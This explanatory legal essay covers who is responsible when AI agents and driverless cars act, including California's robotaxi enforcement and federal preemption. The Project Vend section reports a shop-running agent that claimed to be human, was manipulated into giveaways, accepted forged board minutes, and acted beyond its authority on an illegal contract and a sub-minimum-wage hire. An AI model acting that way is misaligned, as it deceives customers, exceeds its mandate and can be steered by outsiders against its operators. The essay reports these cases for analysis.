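# Who regulates conduct when the AI product is also the operator

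## Why does the law treat a product and its operator separately?

Most countries regulate dangerous activities through two bodies of rules. A *product rule* binds the company that makes or sells a product, and covers how the company must design, test, document or recall it. A carmaker is responsible for a car's brakes, for example. A *conduct rule* binds whoever carries out an activity, as a speed limit binds a driver. The *operator* is whoever uses the product to carry out the activity, such as a motorist, surgeon or shopkeeper.

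AI systems fit this scheme badly. Companies now sell or run systems that drive taxis, order stock, negotiate prices and recruit staff. Such a system is a product, because a company designed it, but it also performs the activity that conduct rules govern. Traffic codes bind drivers, for example, so when a car has no driver, the police have nobody to ticket. Legislatures and courts in the United States, Britain, Germany and the European Union have dealt with the problem in different ways, and it is still unclear who is legally responsible for some of this conduct.

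### The car and its driver

An ordinary car shows what each of the two bodies of rules covers. The manufacturer has to meet technical standards for brakes, lights, seat belts and crash protection. In Britain and the European Union, a public authority approves each type of vehicle before it goes on sale. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal standards, and the regulator checks afterwards. If a safety fault is found later, the manufacturer has to recall the cars and fix it. Anyone injured by a faulty brake can sue the manufacturer.

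The driver has a separate set of duties. A driver has to pass a test, hold a licence, follow the traffic code, and take reasonable care toward other people on the road, even in situations the code doesn't cover. Police and courts can fine drivers, take away their licences or, in serious cases, send them to prison. Bus drivers need a further licence, and losing it can end their livelihood, much as a medical board can end a doctor's career. None of this applies to the manufacturer, so when someone speeds in a car that can do 200 km/h, the driver gets the ticket.

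Three concepts govern who pays when someone gets hurt. *Negligence* is liability for harm that a person causes by failing to take reasonable care. After a crash, for example, a court compares what the driver did with what a reasonable driver would have done. *Strict liability* does not require proof of carelessness. Product liability is the usual example, at least in principle. The injured person must prove a *defect*, meaning the kind of failing in a product that the law requires for its maker to be liable, but not that anyone at the factory was careless. *Vicarious liability* makes one person pay for another's wrong because of their relationship. If a delivery driver runs a red light on the job and hits a cyclist, the employer is liable too. The employer's liability depends on the driver's, so if the driver did nothing wrong, the employer is usually not vicariously liable.

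Treating the product and its operator separately makes sense because the manufacturer and the operator control different things. A carmaker can redesign a brake, but only the driver can decide how to overtake on a wet road ten years later.

### Four assumptions

This arrangement rests on four assumptions, which hold so well for an ordinary car that they are easy to miss:

1. A human decides each act.
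2. The product stays largely as it was when the maker sold it, so that tests before sale remain a fair guide to it afterwards.
3. The maker and the user are different parties.
4. The state can license, fine and deter whoever acts.

An AI agent challenges all four, though not equally. An *AI agent* is an AI system that pursues a goal through a series of actions, using tools and with little human supervision. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) describes the usual design as a language model that the builder surrounds with software for planning (splitting a task into smaller ones), memory (storing information outside the model and fetching it when needed) and tool use (searching the web, querying a company's data, making a payment). An agent can carry out an online fraud, whereas a chatbot can only write the instructions for it.

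The first assumption that AI agents undermine is that a human decides each act. In Kolt's example, a user asks for an overseas holiday, and the agent has to compare destinations, choose one, plan an itinerary, book flights and arrange a visa. No human chooses the flight. Artzt and deVadoss, a lawyer and an AI researcher, argue in *Agentic AI Is acting, but the law still assumes humans* that this upsets the rules on authority, negligence and liability all at once, because those rules assume human conduct: an organisation can normally explain an event by pointing to the person who approved it. Having a person approve every step would defeat much of the purpose of using an agent, and Kolt doubts that human monitors can keep up with a system whose selling point is that it works faster than they do.

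The assumption that a product stays fixed after sale holds less well for AI agents, though it still holds in part. Ordinary software also changes after sale, through updates, but a user can change what an agent can do in an afternoon by connecting it to a bank account or a new database. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) make this point in *Regulating AI Agents* about the EU's AI Act, which they read as assuming that a system's risks stay fairly stable once it is on the market. An agent's risks depend on its surroundings, tools and permissions, and the company that trained the underlying model cannot foresee all of these. Regulators can still learn something from testing an agent before sale, but less than they can learn about a car from a crash test.

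Whether licensing, fines and deterrence work depends on whom the state is trying to reach, and they fail against the AI agent itself. Kolt finds that fines, the loss of a licence and prison deter people because people care about money and freedom, which AI agents by default do not. Giving agents those concerns could make things worse, because an agent that valued its own money would have a conflict of interest with its user, and one that valued its own freedom would have a reason to resist being switched off. Kolt also argues that much of the harm comes from incompetence, which the threat of a fine cannot fix.

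Punishment works on corporations because they own assets and because the people who run them stand to lose money and jobs. An AI agent has neither assets nor managers of its own. This difference answers the objection, which Kolt credits to the legal scholar Lawrence Solum, that the law routinely punishes corporations even though they have no feelings either. The companies that build and use agents do have assets and managers, so deterrence still works on them, provided that some rule makes one of them responsible.

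The AI agent cannot be a defendant either, as the law stands. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, the American Law Institute's 2006 summary of the US law on acting for another, limits the roles of principal and agent to persons: individuals, governments, and organisations or other entities that can legally hold rights and owe duties. It describes computer programs as "instrumentalities of the persons who use them". As Kolt points out, the drafters qualified that sentence with the words "at present", and some scholars think that more autonomous systems deserve different treatment. For now, an AI agent is an agent only in the engineering sense. It cannot owe a debt, hold a driving licence or commit the wrong for which an employer would be vicariously liable.

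### Who runs the system

Whether maker and user are still different parties depends on the business model, and two cases need separate treatment.

Some companies both build an AI system and run it. The clearest example is a robotaxi firm that develops its own driving software, owns the cars and sends them out to passengers, who have no more control over the driving than they would in a taxi with a human driver. This arrangement simplifies matters in one way, because a single company with money and staff controls both the design and the daily operation. But the conduct rules were written for a human at the wheel, so lawmakers have to decide which of them now apply to the company, and in what form.

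In the second case, a customer runs the system. The customer is legally the operator and must still follow the ordinary conduct rules of its trade, but it does not choose the system's individual acts. Andon Labs, a San Francisco start-up that tests AI systems for safety, deliberately put itself in this position. According to Stan (2026), in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, the company signed a three-year lease on a shop, gave an agent called Luna $100,000 and a company card, and told it to open a store and make a profit. Luna, which runs on Claude, a model from the AI developer Anthropic, picked the stock, set the prices and opening hours, and hired the staff. The shop has made sales but no profit.

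Andon Labs remains the legal employer, as Fortune (2026) reported, and guarantees the two full-time workers their pay and legal protections. The first dismissal came in August 2026, of a worker who had arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier and then lost track of it. It recommended letting the worker go only after Andon Labs intervened and asked it to search its memory for the policy and assess whether the worker was still a good fit. Humans at the company reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. For dismissal, where employment law is strictest, Andon Labs thus returned to the old assumption that a human decides. It did not do so for the prices, the stock or the months of warnings before the dismissal, and a firm that wants to save money on managers will be tempted to leave dismissals to the AI as well.

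### Project Vend

Anthropic and Andon Labs had already tried the idea on a smaller scale. Anthropic's *Project Vend*, published in June 2025, describes how an agent using the model Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a shop in Anthropic's office for about a month. The shop was a small fridge topped with baskets, with a tablet for checkout. Anthropic told the agent that it owned a vending machine, that it should make a profit by stocking popular products from wholesalers, and that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. The agent decided what to sell and set the prices. It could also search the web, keep notes, and message customers and Andon Labs. Andon Labs' staff restocked the shop and, without the agent's knowledge, played the wholesaler.

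The agent quickly found suppliers for a Dutch chocolate milk that someone had asked for, and it refused orders for sensitive items. But it did not take an offer of $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, and for a time it told customers to pay into an account that did not exist. After an employee jokingly asked for a cube of tungsten, a heavy metal, it began stocking metal cubes, quoted prices without checking what they cost, and sold them at a loss. Customers persuaded it to give them discount codes and occasionally free items. When one customer questioned its 25% discount for Anthropic employees, who were nearly all of its customers, it announced a plan to end the discounts but was offering them again within days. It also claimed for a while to be a human who would deliver goods in a blue blazer and red tie. The shop lost money, and the metal cubes caused the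 steepest drop.

A lawyer would have trouble finding a single faulty act in that month that explains the loss. A shopkeeper may sell a cube below cost, give a discount or turn down a good offer, and none of these alone is a malfunction. Gardhouse and colleagues use the experiment to argue that the failure showed only over the whole run, not in any one wrong output or safety violation. The causes that Anthropic suggests are also spread across several parties. It suspects that the developer's training of the model to be helpful made it too quick to agree to requests. The agent also lacked good search tools and a way to keep track of customers, which are matters of setup, and the customers kept pushing it.

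A trial at the *Wall Street Journal* that autumn added another party. The reporter Joanna Stern, whose account To Vima republished, let a version of the agent run a machine in the newsroom for three weeks. Anthropic supplied the model, Andon Labs built and installed the system, Stern stocked the shelves by hand, and nearly 70 journalists tried to talk the agent out of its money. It bought a PlayStation 5 and a live fish, gave away nearly everything, and was soon more than $1,000 in the red. Anthropic then switched to a newer model and added a second agent as "CEO". A reporter produced forged board minutes suspending all for-profit sales, and both agents accepted them and made everything free again. Anthropic noted that the model had fewer safeguards than the versions it sells, so the episode is weak evidence of how a commercial product would behave, but it illustrates how many people can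 influence one agent's conduct. Gardhouse and colleagues call this the "many-hands problem", in which control and knowledge lie with several parties and none of them sees the whole risk.

The sums were trivial and nobody needed to sue, but some of the agents' other acts came close to breaking conduct rules. Anthropic's *Project Vend* report of December 2025, which covers a second phase with newer models and better tools, describes an employee who asked to fix a price now for a large quantity of onions in January. The agents researched suppliers and drew up terms for 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound, under which the two sides would settle the difference if the market price moved. Another employee then told them that a 1958 US law bans onion futures contracts. On another occasion, the shopkeeping agent heard of thefts and began negotiating to hire a member of staff as a security guard at $10 an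 hour, which is below California's minimum wage. The agent had no authority to hire anyone.

Unlike the losses, these are single acts that a lawyer could point to, but it is difficult to identify a person who committed them. No human at Anthropic or Andon Labs chose to offer an onion contract, and it is hard to call the model defective for failing to recall an obscure statute that many human shopkeepers would not have known either.

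Better models will not remove this problem, because an onion futures contract is illegal whether or not the shop makes money on it. They have, however, removed much of the bad trading. Anthropic reports that loss-making weeks had largely disappeared by the end of the second phase. On Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a test in which models run a simulated vending business for a year, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra finished with an average of about $15,500 in the bank.

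## Who answers when a driverless car breaks a traffic law in the United States?

Traffic law in the United States is mostly state law, so the answer varies by state. Traffic codes are written for drivers, so many states have added rules for cars with an *automated driving system* (ADS), hardware and software that can do all of the driving on a sustained basis, at least under set conditions. Police in Texas and Arizona can write the company an ordinary ticket, while police in California report the company to the agency that gives it permission to operate.

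### A traffic stop in San Bruno

Early on 27 September 2025, police looking for drunk drivers in San Bruno, south of San Francisco, saw a car make an illegal U-turn. They pulled it over and found nobody behind the wheel. The car was a robotaxi from Waymo, which is owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet. The officers didn't write a ticket. In a post quoted by Newsday (2025), the police explained that their "citation books don't have a box for 'robot'". They reported a glitch to Waymo.

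A San Bruno sergeant said that police could ticket only a human driver or operator for a moving violation, whereas they can leave a parking ticket with the vehicle. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) read the law the same way. Its spokesman, Jonathan Groveman, said in the Miami Herald's *Robotaxis that violate California rules of the road will soon be ticketed* (2026) that a citation had to go to a licensed person and that the violation then counted against that person's driving licence.

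Since 2012, California's Vehicle Code has defined the operator of an autonomous vehicle as the person in the driver's seat or, if the seat is empty, the person who causes the technology to engage. In law, a "person" can be a corporation, so Waymo was arguably the operator of the car in San Bruno. But Waymo has no driving licence, and the ticketing procedure required one.

### California's notice of noncompliance

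California's legislature responded in 2024 with Assembly Bill 1777, which created a separate document for driverless cars, the *notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance*. The law needed detailed rules from the DMV before it could take effect. The DMV adopted them on 28 April 2026, and police have been able to issue notices since 1 July. The procedure, which the California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* sets out, has five steps:

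1. A police officer sees a driverless car break a traffic law and fills in the notice. The officer may do this but does not have to. The form gives the alleged violation, the date, time and place, the number plate, and confirmation that the ADS was driving.
2. The officer delivers the notice to the manufacturer. After a traffic stop, the officer leaves it in the car with the registration and insurance papers, or hands it to a company employee who comes to the scene. If the officer did not stop the car, copies go to the manufacturer and the DMV within 72 hours of the incident.
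3. The manufacturer sends the notice to the DMV within 72 hours of receiving it. The deadline falls to 24 hours if the officer marked the notice for priority review, which is possible when the car's driving seemed to put others at risk of injury.
4. The DMV reviews the incident and can demand more information, such as camera footage, the car's speed, and the braking and steering commands that the ADS gave.
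5. The DMV decides what the manufacturer has to fix, if anything. If the manufacturer cannot fix the problem, or the violations continue, the DMV can restrict or suspend its permit.

The "manufacturer" here is the company that equips the car with its driving system, so Waymo, not Jaguar, is responsible for Waymo's Jaguars. The DMV chose to send notices to the manufacturer because, in Groveman's words, it is "the entity responsible for correcting the behavior". If a driverless car were privately owned, the notice would still go to the manufacturer, not the owner.

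The system's weak point is getting notices to the manufacturer and the DMV. The statute, Public.Law's *Vehicle Code section 38752*, counts the 72 hours from when the officer issues the notice, but lets the DMV set a different deadline. Companies objected that a notice sent by post might take longer than that to reach them, and the DMV agreed to count from receipt. In its *Final Statement of Reasons*, the California DMV accepts that, as a result, a manufacturer that never receives a notice has broken no rule. After a traffic stop, the rules do not require the officer to send the DMV a copy of the notice, so the department may depend on the company to report its own car.

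A paper notice can easily get lost when a car has no driver. Maxwell (2026), in *Waymo Tailgates, Tries to Pass CHP Blockade In SF*, describes a Waymo that drove through San Francisco in November with a parking ticket still stuck to its windshield. The California DMV tries to limit the problem by requiring manufacturers to keep their contact details accurate and the storage place for notices accessible. The department also warns in its *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026), a memo to the industry, that reporting a notice late can itself lead to the restriction, suspension or loss of a permit.

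The DMV does not seem to have published a count of notices, so it is hard to tell how often police use them or what the department does with them.

### How a notice differs from a ticket

Suppose that a car in California runs a red light in front of a patrol car. The consequences depend on whether a human was driving:

| | Human driver | Driverless car |
|---|---|---|
| Who receives the document | The driver | The manufacturer |
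| Fine | $100, which surcharges and fees raise to nearly $500 | None |
| Record | One point on the driver's record | A report to the DMV, without points |
| Who hears a dispute | A traffic court | The DMV, if it acts against the permit |
| Repeated violations | Four points in a year can cost the driver the licence | The DMV can restrict or suspend the permit, but no set number of notices triggers this |

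California benefits mainly because the notice reaches someone who can change how every car in the fleet drives. A fine for running a red light may make one human driver more careful, but if an ADS runs the light because its software misjudged a yellow, other cars with the same software may well do the same, and one update can correct them all. The evidence is also better. A traffic court often has only the officer's and the driver's accounts, whereas the DMV can ask for the sensor data and for every other incident of the same type. Its rules list running a red light as an example of unsafe driving that may justify a faster demand for information.

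A human driver who runs a red light owes a fine even if nobody was near the crossing, while the company behind a driverless car owes nothing unless the DMV decides to act. The DMV has wide discretion over whether to do so. It first proposed fixed deadlines for companies to answer its requests for information, but dropped them after companies complained, and now asks for a good-faith answer "within a reasonable time".

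California's process also lacks an independent court. Under the statute, a notice creates no presumption that the car is unsafe, and the manufacturer can still dispute what happened. This is fair to the company, but there is no trial because no fine is at stake, so a judge may never decide whether the car ran the light. A formal hearing takes place only if the DMV acts against the permit, and the DMV's director or an officer the director appoints presides over it. Some violations will therefore end in a private exchange between a company and its regulator, without the court record that a human driver's case would have produced.

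### Texas, Arizona and Florida

Other states still use the ordinary ticket but have changed who receives it. Section 545.453 of the Texas Transportation Code, which dates from 2017, treats the owner of the ADS as the car's operator for the purpose of assessing compliance with traffic law, whether or not the owner is in the car. The statute also treats the system as licensed to drive, which removes the obstacle that stopped the police in San Bruno.

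If a robotaxi runs a red light in Austin, the officer can cite the company that owns the driving system. The company faces the same fine as a human driver, up to $200 plus court costs, and can contest the ticket in court. The rule works well for a robotaxi firm that owns both the cars and the software. It is less clear for a car that a family buys with the driving system built in, because the system's "owner" could be the family or the software company. A 2025 law also requires companies that carry passengers or goods without a human driver to hold a state authorisation. The Texas DMV can suspend or revoke it, which gives the state a way to address repeated violations as well as ticket individual ones.

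Arizona gets a similar result by requiring a written statement. Under House Bill 2813, a 2021 law, a person or company must file the statement with the state's transportation department before anyone may run a car without a human driver. Whoever files it acknowledges that they may receive a traffic citation if the car breaks the law. If a robotaxi runs a red light in Phoenix, the officer knows whom to cite, and the company can hardly say that someone else was driving. This seems the neatest of the solutions because it doesn't depend on who owns the car or who wrote the software.

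Section 316.85 of the Florida Statutes deems the automated driving system (ADS) to be the operator of the car whenever it is engaged. The passenger is therefore not to blame if the car runs a red light, and a car without a human can satisfy rules written for drivers. But software cannot be a defendant, so an officer still has to find a person or company to ticket, and this rule doesn't specify which company that should be. Red-light cameras avoid the problem because Florida sends camera tickets to the vehicle's registered owner, but most traffic violations don't happen in front of a camera.

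Tickets may do little to change how a large company behaves. Parking tickets offer some evidence, because police have always been able to give them to Waymo. *Waymo Slapped With About 8,300 Traffic tickets in 18 Months* (Herger, 2026) reports that the company received 4,178 parking tickets in San Francisco in 2025 and another 4,131 between January 1 and July 17, 2026. The fines totaled $957,008, or about $115 a ticket. Waymo's service was growing, so the figures don't prove that its cars parked worse. They suggest that fines of this size had not made the company stop, and that it may treat them as a cost of picking up passengers. A fine for running a red light is larger, but still small for a company of Waymo's size.

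Tickets have other advantages that strengthen the case for them. A ticket in Texas or Arizona creates a public record, gives the company a chance to clear itself in court, and doesn't depend on a state agency having the time or will to investigate. California could issue tickets and still use its permit powers. A fine alongside the notice would have kept a definite penalty for each violation, though at today's amounts that penalty would be mostly symbolic.

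### Taking Waymo off the freeway

The permit is roughly a driverless-car company's equivalent of a driver's licence. To get one, a company must complete at least 50,000 test miles with a safety driver and then at least 50,000 without one. It must also prepare a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for its stated use. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) also announced more targeted sanctions. The DMV can now cut the size of a fleet, keep it off certain roads, limit its speed, stop it from driving in bad weather, or require a human in the car.

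The strongest test of these powers so far came on 11 November 2026, when the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in California. Two incidents in the San Francisco Bay Area led to the order. Three Waymos drove into an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. On Interstate 280, another tried to pass California Highway Patrol cars that were running a traffic break (holding back the traffic behind them). An officer had to swerve in front of the Waymo to slow it down.

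Reports differ on when the incidents happened. Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, dates them to 5 and 6 November, while Maxwell dates the one involving the Highway Patrol to 10 November, a day before the order. By either account, the DMV acted within a week.

The earlier history mattered more than the two incidents alone. After Waymos drove into construction zones on 18 May, the DMV imposed an earlier set of restrictions and Waymo paused its freeway rides nationwide. The company then recalled its cars under federal law, updated the software, and resumed the rides in late July. When the problem came back, Groveman told KQED (*‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, 2026) that the driverless freeway service posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" because of repeated incursions into zones where people were working.

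The 2026 rules let the DMV restrict a permit immediately in cases of "imminent hazard," and the DMV probably used this power. Normally it must give 30 days' written notice before suspending or revoking a permit, but an immediate restriction takes effect before the company can contest it. The company has five days to request a hearing, which the DMV must hold within 21 days of the request. The restriction stays in force in the meantime.

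Under this test, the DMV only had to find that the company's cars, as a fleet, were too dangerous on one type of road. It did not have to identify a driver, the problem that stumped the police in San Bruno, and it did not have to prove a traffic offence or wait for someone to get hurt. Nor did it need a notice of noncompliance, and it is unclear whether officers wrote one for either incident.

Waymo replied that the construction-zone incidents had caused no collisions or injuries, and that it was working with the DMV to return to the freeways. It also stopped freeway rides in its other markets, where the DMV has no authority, while it reviewed its performance. Potter quotes the company as calling the episodes "largely isolated incidents", and Waymo says more generally that its cars have a much lower rate of injury crashes than human drivers. Both claims may be true, but they do not fully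 answer the DMV's concern that a known fault had returned after Waymo said it had dealt with it, in a place where road workers stand close to moving cars.

The order was far more serious for Waymo than any ticket, because it barred the whole fleet from the freeways and made passengers' journeys longer. A human driver who tried to pass a police traffic break might face a fine or the loss of one licence. The order was still milder than the action against Cruise, General Motors' former robotaxi company, which lost both its deployment permit and its driverless testing permit, according to a California State Assembly paper. Waymo can still operate on city streets, where it provides more than half a million trips a week across its markets. It can also keep testing on freeways with a trained specialist in the car, according to Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent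 hazard" warning*.

The sanction was quick and hard to ignore, but it came only after the same type of failure had happened repeatedly. It also depended on an attentive regulator and on incidents that were easy to see. If a robotaxi occasionally runs a red light on an empty street at night, a similar sanction is much less likely, and in California there would be no fine either.

The restriction still appears to be in force as of early December 2026, and the DMV has given no date for lifting it. According to MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026), Waymo must first provide evidence that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations on the freeway.

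## Does federal product law or state traffic law govern how a driverless car drives?

Both do, and Congress has not settled the boundary between them. US federal law covers the design, construction and performance of vehicles, while state law covers drivers and traffic. The two overlap for driverless cars because a rule about how the software performs is also a rule about how the car drives.

### The division of powers

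The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), part of the US Department of Transportation, sets the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards for equipment such as brakes, mirrors and airbags. It also investigates defects and oversees recalls. The states license drivers, register vehicles, write and enforce traffic laws, and regulate insurance and liability. NHTSA's *Automated Driving Systems 2.0*, its 2017 guidance for state legislatures, lists these federal and state duties and recommends keeping them largely unchanged for automated driving.

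The same guidance asks states to leave the "safety design and performance" of an ADS to the federal government. But an ADS's performance is mostly its driving. If it fails to yield to a pedestrian, NHTSA may see a faulty product, while the police may see a traffic offence. A more recent NHTSA presentation, *An Overview of the NHTSA Office of Automation Safety Activities* (Balk, 2026), acknowledges the overlap by placing "shared safety oversight" between its federal and state columns.

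Federal law can displace state law, which lawyers call *preemption*. Under the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act, when a federal standard for an aspect of a vehicle's performance is in effect, any state standard for that aspect must be identical. *Here's Where Federal Automated Driving Law Stands*, by the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith, explains that states may set standards where no federal one exists and that they keep the main responsibility for safe operation on the road.

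No federal standard yet sets how well an automated driving system (ADS) must drive. In his January 2026 speech *CES*, NHTSA administrator Jonathan Morrison confirmed that any vehicle that meets existing standards can go on public roads. States have set their own rules instead, and by June 2026, 43 had passed laws on automated vehicles, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Safety Considerations for Automated Passenger Vehicles* (2026).

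### The letter to Google

In 2016, NHTSA had to decide who counts as the driver of a driverless car. Google's self-driving project, which later became Waymo, wanted to build a car without a steering wheel or pedals. Federal standards define the driver as the occupant sitting immediately behind the steering control, and no one in this car would fit that definition. Google suggested that NHTSA either treat the word "driver" as meaningless for its car or read it as referring to the self-driving system.

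In its letter of reply, *Interpretation ID* (2016), NHTSA chose the second reading. It reasoned that if no occupant can drive the car, the driver is "whatever (as opposed to whoever) is doing the driving". Here that was the self-driving system, which NHTSA classed as an item of motor vehicle equipment.

This answer makes the system both equipment, which NHTSA regulates, and a driver, which the states regulate. But the agency limited its interpretation to the federal standards and the facts Google had described. Its letter did not license the software to drive or establish whom the police should ticket.

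NHTSA also gave Google less than the company wanted. The brake standard required a foot control, and the agency could not waive that requirement by interpretation for a driver with "neither feet nor hands". Google would have to seek an exemption or wait for a new rule. NHTSA also had no test for whether a warning light was "visible" to a computer, and it refused to treat the car as compliant until it had one. NHTSA (2020) later dropped the position that a manufacturer could certify a vehicle only if the agency could test it.

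NHTSA took longer to act on the brake rule, proposing to remove the pedal requirement for driverless cars only in June 2026, more than ten years after Google's request. Until the agency changes the remaining standards, a company whose design does not comply can ask for an exemption, which covers at most 2,500 vehicles a year. Most robotaxi firms have avoided the problem by keeping the steering wheel and pedals.

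### Recalls for bad driving

NHTSA can act against dangerous driving even when no federal standard covers it. A manufacturer must recall a vehicle or piece of equipment whose defect poses an unreasonable risk to safety, even if the product meets every federal standard. Since an automated driving system is equipment, the way it drives can be the defect. NHTSA may learn of a problem from crash reports, the police or the public, and its investigations usually take between 4 and 18 months. The manufacturer must fix the defect at its own expense, sometimes by sending new software to the cars. Manufacturers can also start a recall without waiting for NHTSA.

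Waymo, for example, recalled thousands of vehicles after its cars drove through construction zones at speed, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). The remedy was a software update meant to change how the cars drive, so nobody had to replace a part.

Waymo's cars repeatedly failed to slow or stop for school buses. Every state makes this a traffic offence when a bus is letting children on or off. If NHTSA treats such a failure as a defect, it is using federal product law to make a car follow a state traffic rule.

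Recalls are a limited substitute for traffic enforcement. NHTSA must find an unreasonable safety risk to require one, and one illegal U-turn on a quiet road would hardly qualify. A recall also doesn't penalize the individual violations that led to it. And it may not fix the problem the first time, as Waymo's repeated construction-zone incidents showed.

The defect power could still extend to more of the driver's traditional duties. Smith points out that a car doesn't become legally defective today just because its tyres have gone bald; the driver is at fault for taking it out. With an ADS, however, regulators could find a defect in software that lets the car drive on bald tyres, since a reasonable human would have refused.

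### NHTSA's planned driving test

NHTSA now wants a standard for how automated vehicles drive. Morrison told Bloomberg in July 2026 that the agency would identify "behavioral competencies" for these vehicles and objective tests to measure them. The agency hopes to finish before President Trump's term ends in January 2029. The federal regulatory agenda scheduled the first step, a request for public comment, for October 2026.

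That timetable looks optimistic. NHTSA asked for comments on a similar safety framework in 2020 and was still analysing them in July 2026. It has completed one of its rulemakings on automated vehicles since 2018, the one that adapted the rules on protecting occupants in a crash.

Smith argues that a federal standard specific to automated driving could preempt some state requirements, so if NHTSA finishes the new standard, it could displace state rules without any action by Congress. He also expects the rulemaking to fall under a long-standing executive order that requires agencies to consult state and local officials early. The agenda entry is marked "No" under "Federalism". That may only reflect how early the project is, but state officials have reason to watch it.

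### The SELF DRIVE Act of 2026

Congress could set the boundary between federal product law and state traffic law itself. The leading bill for passenger cars is H.R. 7390, the *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026*, which Representative Bob Latta introduced on 5 February. It would forbid a manufacturer to sell an ADS, or introduce one into interstate commerce, without a safety case. The safety case would have to describe the system's hardware and software, the conditions in which it can drive, and the evidence that it poses no unreasonable risk of accidents, death or injury. NHTSA could demand to see the safety case but would not have to approve it before the cars went on the road.

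The safety case must also explain how the vehicle meets a list of competencies, including that the ADS "can comply with any applicable State or local traffic law". A speed limit in Austin would still bind whoever Texas treats as the operator, but federal product law would also require the manufacturer to explain how the vehicle can obey it.

If a car that is able to stop at red lights runs one, it has broken state law, but because the bill says "can", its manufacturer has not necessarily broken federal law. A hundred such violations would be stronger evidence than one that the safety case is wrong. The bill also lets the Secretary of Transportation define, modify or interpret the competencies, so federal officials could decide how reliably a car must obey traffic law to count as competent. They might have to decide, for example, whether software passes if it crosses a solid line to get around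 a parked lorry.

The bill would bar states from prohibiting a manufacturer, "in whole or in part", from making, selling, importing or introducing into interstate commerce an automated driving system that has a safety case. It would also bar states from requiring manufacturers to report serious crashes to them. States would keep their authority over traffic laws, vehicle registration, safety and emissions inspections, congestion management, insurance, general consumer protection and environmental law. A separate clause protects state laws on dealers, sales and repairs. Complying with the federal requirements would not exempt a company from liability at common law, the judge-made law under which injured people usually sue.

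The 2026 bill's list of exceptions does not include driver licensing. The first SELF DRIVE Act, H.R. 3388, which the House passed by voice vote in 2017, had a broader ban and a longer list of exceptions. It barred state rules on the design, construction or performance of automated vehicles in general, but expressly preserved state laws on licensing, law enforcement and crash investigations, as long as they did not unreasonably restrict the technology.

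The omission of licensing is odd, because NHTSA's 2017 guidance recommended that states license the companies that test or run automated vehicles. It may be an oversight, since the bill has other drafting problems. It cites paragraph (5) for a list of competencies that is in paragraph (4), and it does not specify which section of the US Code the preemption paragraph would amend.

### Would a permit suspension survive?

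If the bill became law as written and California's DMV then suspended the permit of a robotaxi company with a valid safety case, the company would probably sue, and it would have a reasonable argument. Without the permit, it cannot offer driverless rides in the state, so it could call the suspension a partial prohibition on introducing its system into commerce. It could add that Congress knew how to protect licensing, since the House had done so in 2017, but left that protection out.

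The DMV would first argue that the bill restricts state laws against making, selling, importing and introducing a system into commerce, but doesn't mention operating one. A suspended company could still build its cars in California, sell them and run them in Nevada. On this reading, the missing licensing clause matters less, because the state doesn't need an exception from a ban that doesn't cover suspensions. If the suspension followed repeated traffic violations, the DMV could also rely on its preserved authority over traffic laws.

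The DMV has the better argument, at least for a suspension that responds to bad driving. Other state measures would fare differently:

| State measure | Likely result | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| A ticket for running a red light | Survives | The bill preserves traffic laws |
| A freeway restriction after repeated incidents | Probably survives | It limits operation and responds to conduct on the road |
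| A permit that requires 50,000 driverless test miles before any service starts | Uncertain | It keeps out a system that already has a federal safety case |
| A ban on selling driverless cars | Fails | The bill prohibits this directly |
| A duty to report a crash that sends someone to hospital | Fails | The bill prohibits this directly |

The bill also requires NHTSA to turn the safety-case requirement into a federal motor vehicle safety standard by 30 September 2027. Under the older preemption rule, any state standard on the same aspect of performance would then have to be identical to the federal one. The list of preserved powers would not prevent this, because it limits only the new preemption paragraph. California's safety-case requirement looks most at risk, although a court might decide that a permit condition is not a vehicle standard.

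The ban on states requiring crash reports could weaken their power to suspend, even if that power survives in principle. Manufacturers would report serious crashes to a federal database within 30 days, or within 10 days of learning of the crash if that is later, and state agencies could then get access to the reports. California's DMV could still demand information about incidents like those on the freeways, but after a serious crash it might have to rely on the police or wait for the federal data. Smith notes that Cruise misled the public about a crash. A state regulator would want to question such a company at once.

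Common-law liability is also less secure than the bill's wording suggests. The existing Vehicle Safety Act similarly protects lawsuits, but the Supreme Court has held that a federal standard can sometimes block them. Smith calls the two leading decisions "notoriously incongruent".

### One national rule or many state rules

Supporters of a national rule point out that a company uses much the same software everywhere. If Arizona accepts a system and a neighbouring state demands another year of testing, the delay may add little safety. In its agenda entry, NHTSA complains of a "patchwork" of state laws, and the Congressional Research Service reports that some experts say the variation makes deployment harder. States can also have motives other than safety, such as protecting taxi drivers' jobs. If driverless cars do cause far fewer injuries, each year of unnecessary delay means more people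 are hurt.

The states can reply that the federal government has little to put in place of their rules. It has no driving test, and under H.R. 7390 the manufacturer would write the safety case for its own product. Local officials also see problems first. *San Francisco is taking its Waymo worries to Washington* (DiFeliciantonio, July 2026) reported that the city was taking its concerns to the federal government after traffic jams on 4 July and malfunctions during a power outage. A stalled robotaxi can block a street for hours, but it is a poor candidate for a recall because it may never injure anyone.

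NHTSA's response to blocked emergency vehicles supports the states' argument that they can act faster. That month, its parent department warned that a car that "cannot safely interact with first responders is a danger to the general public", according to Law360's *NHTSA Says AVs Must Stop Interfering With First Responders*. Morrison called the interference unacceptable, but the next step was a series of meetings with developers. California's DMV can restrict a permit while those meetings take place.

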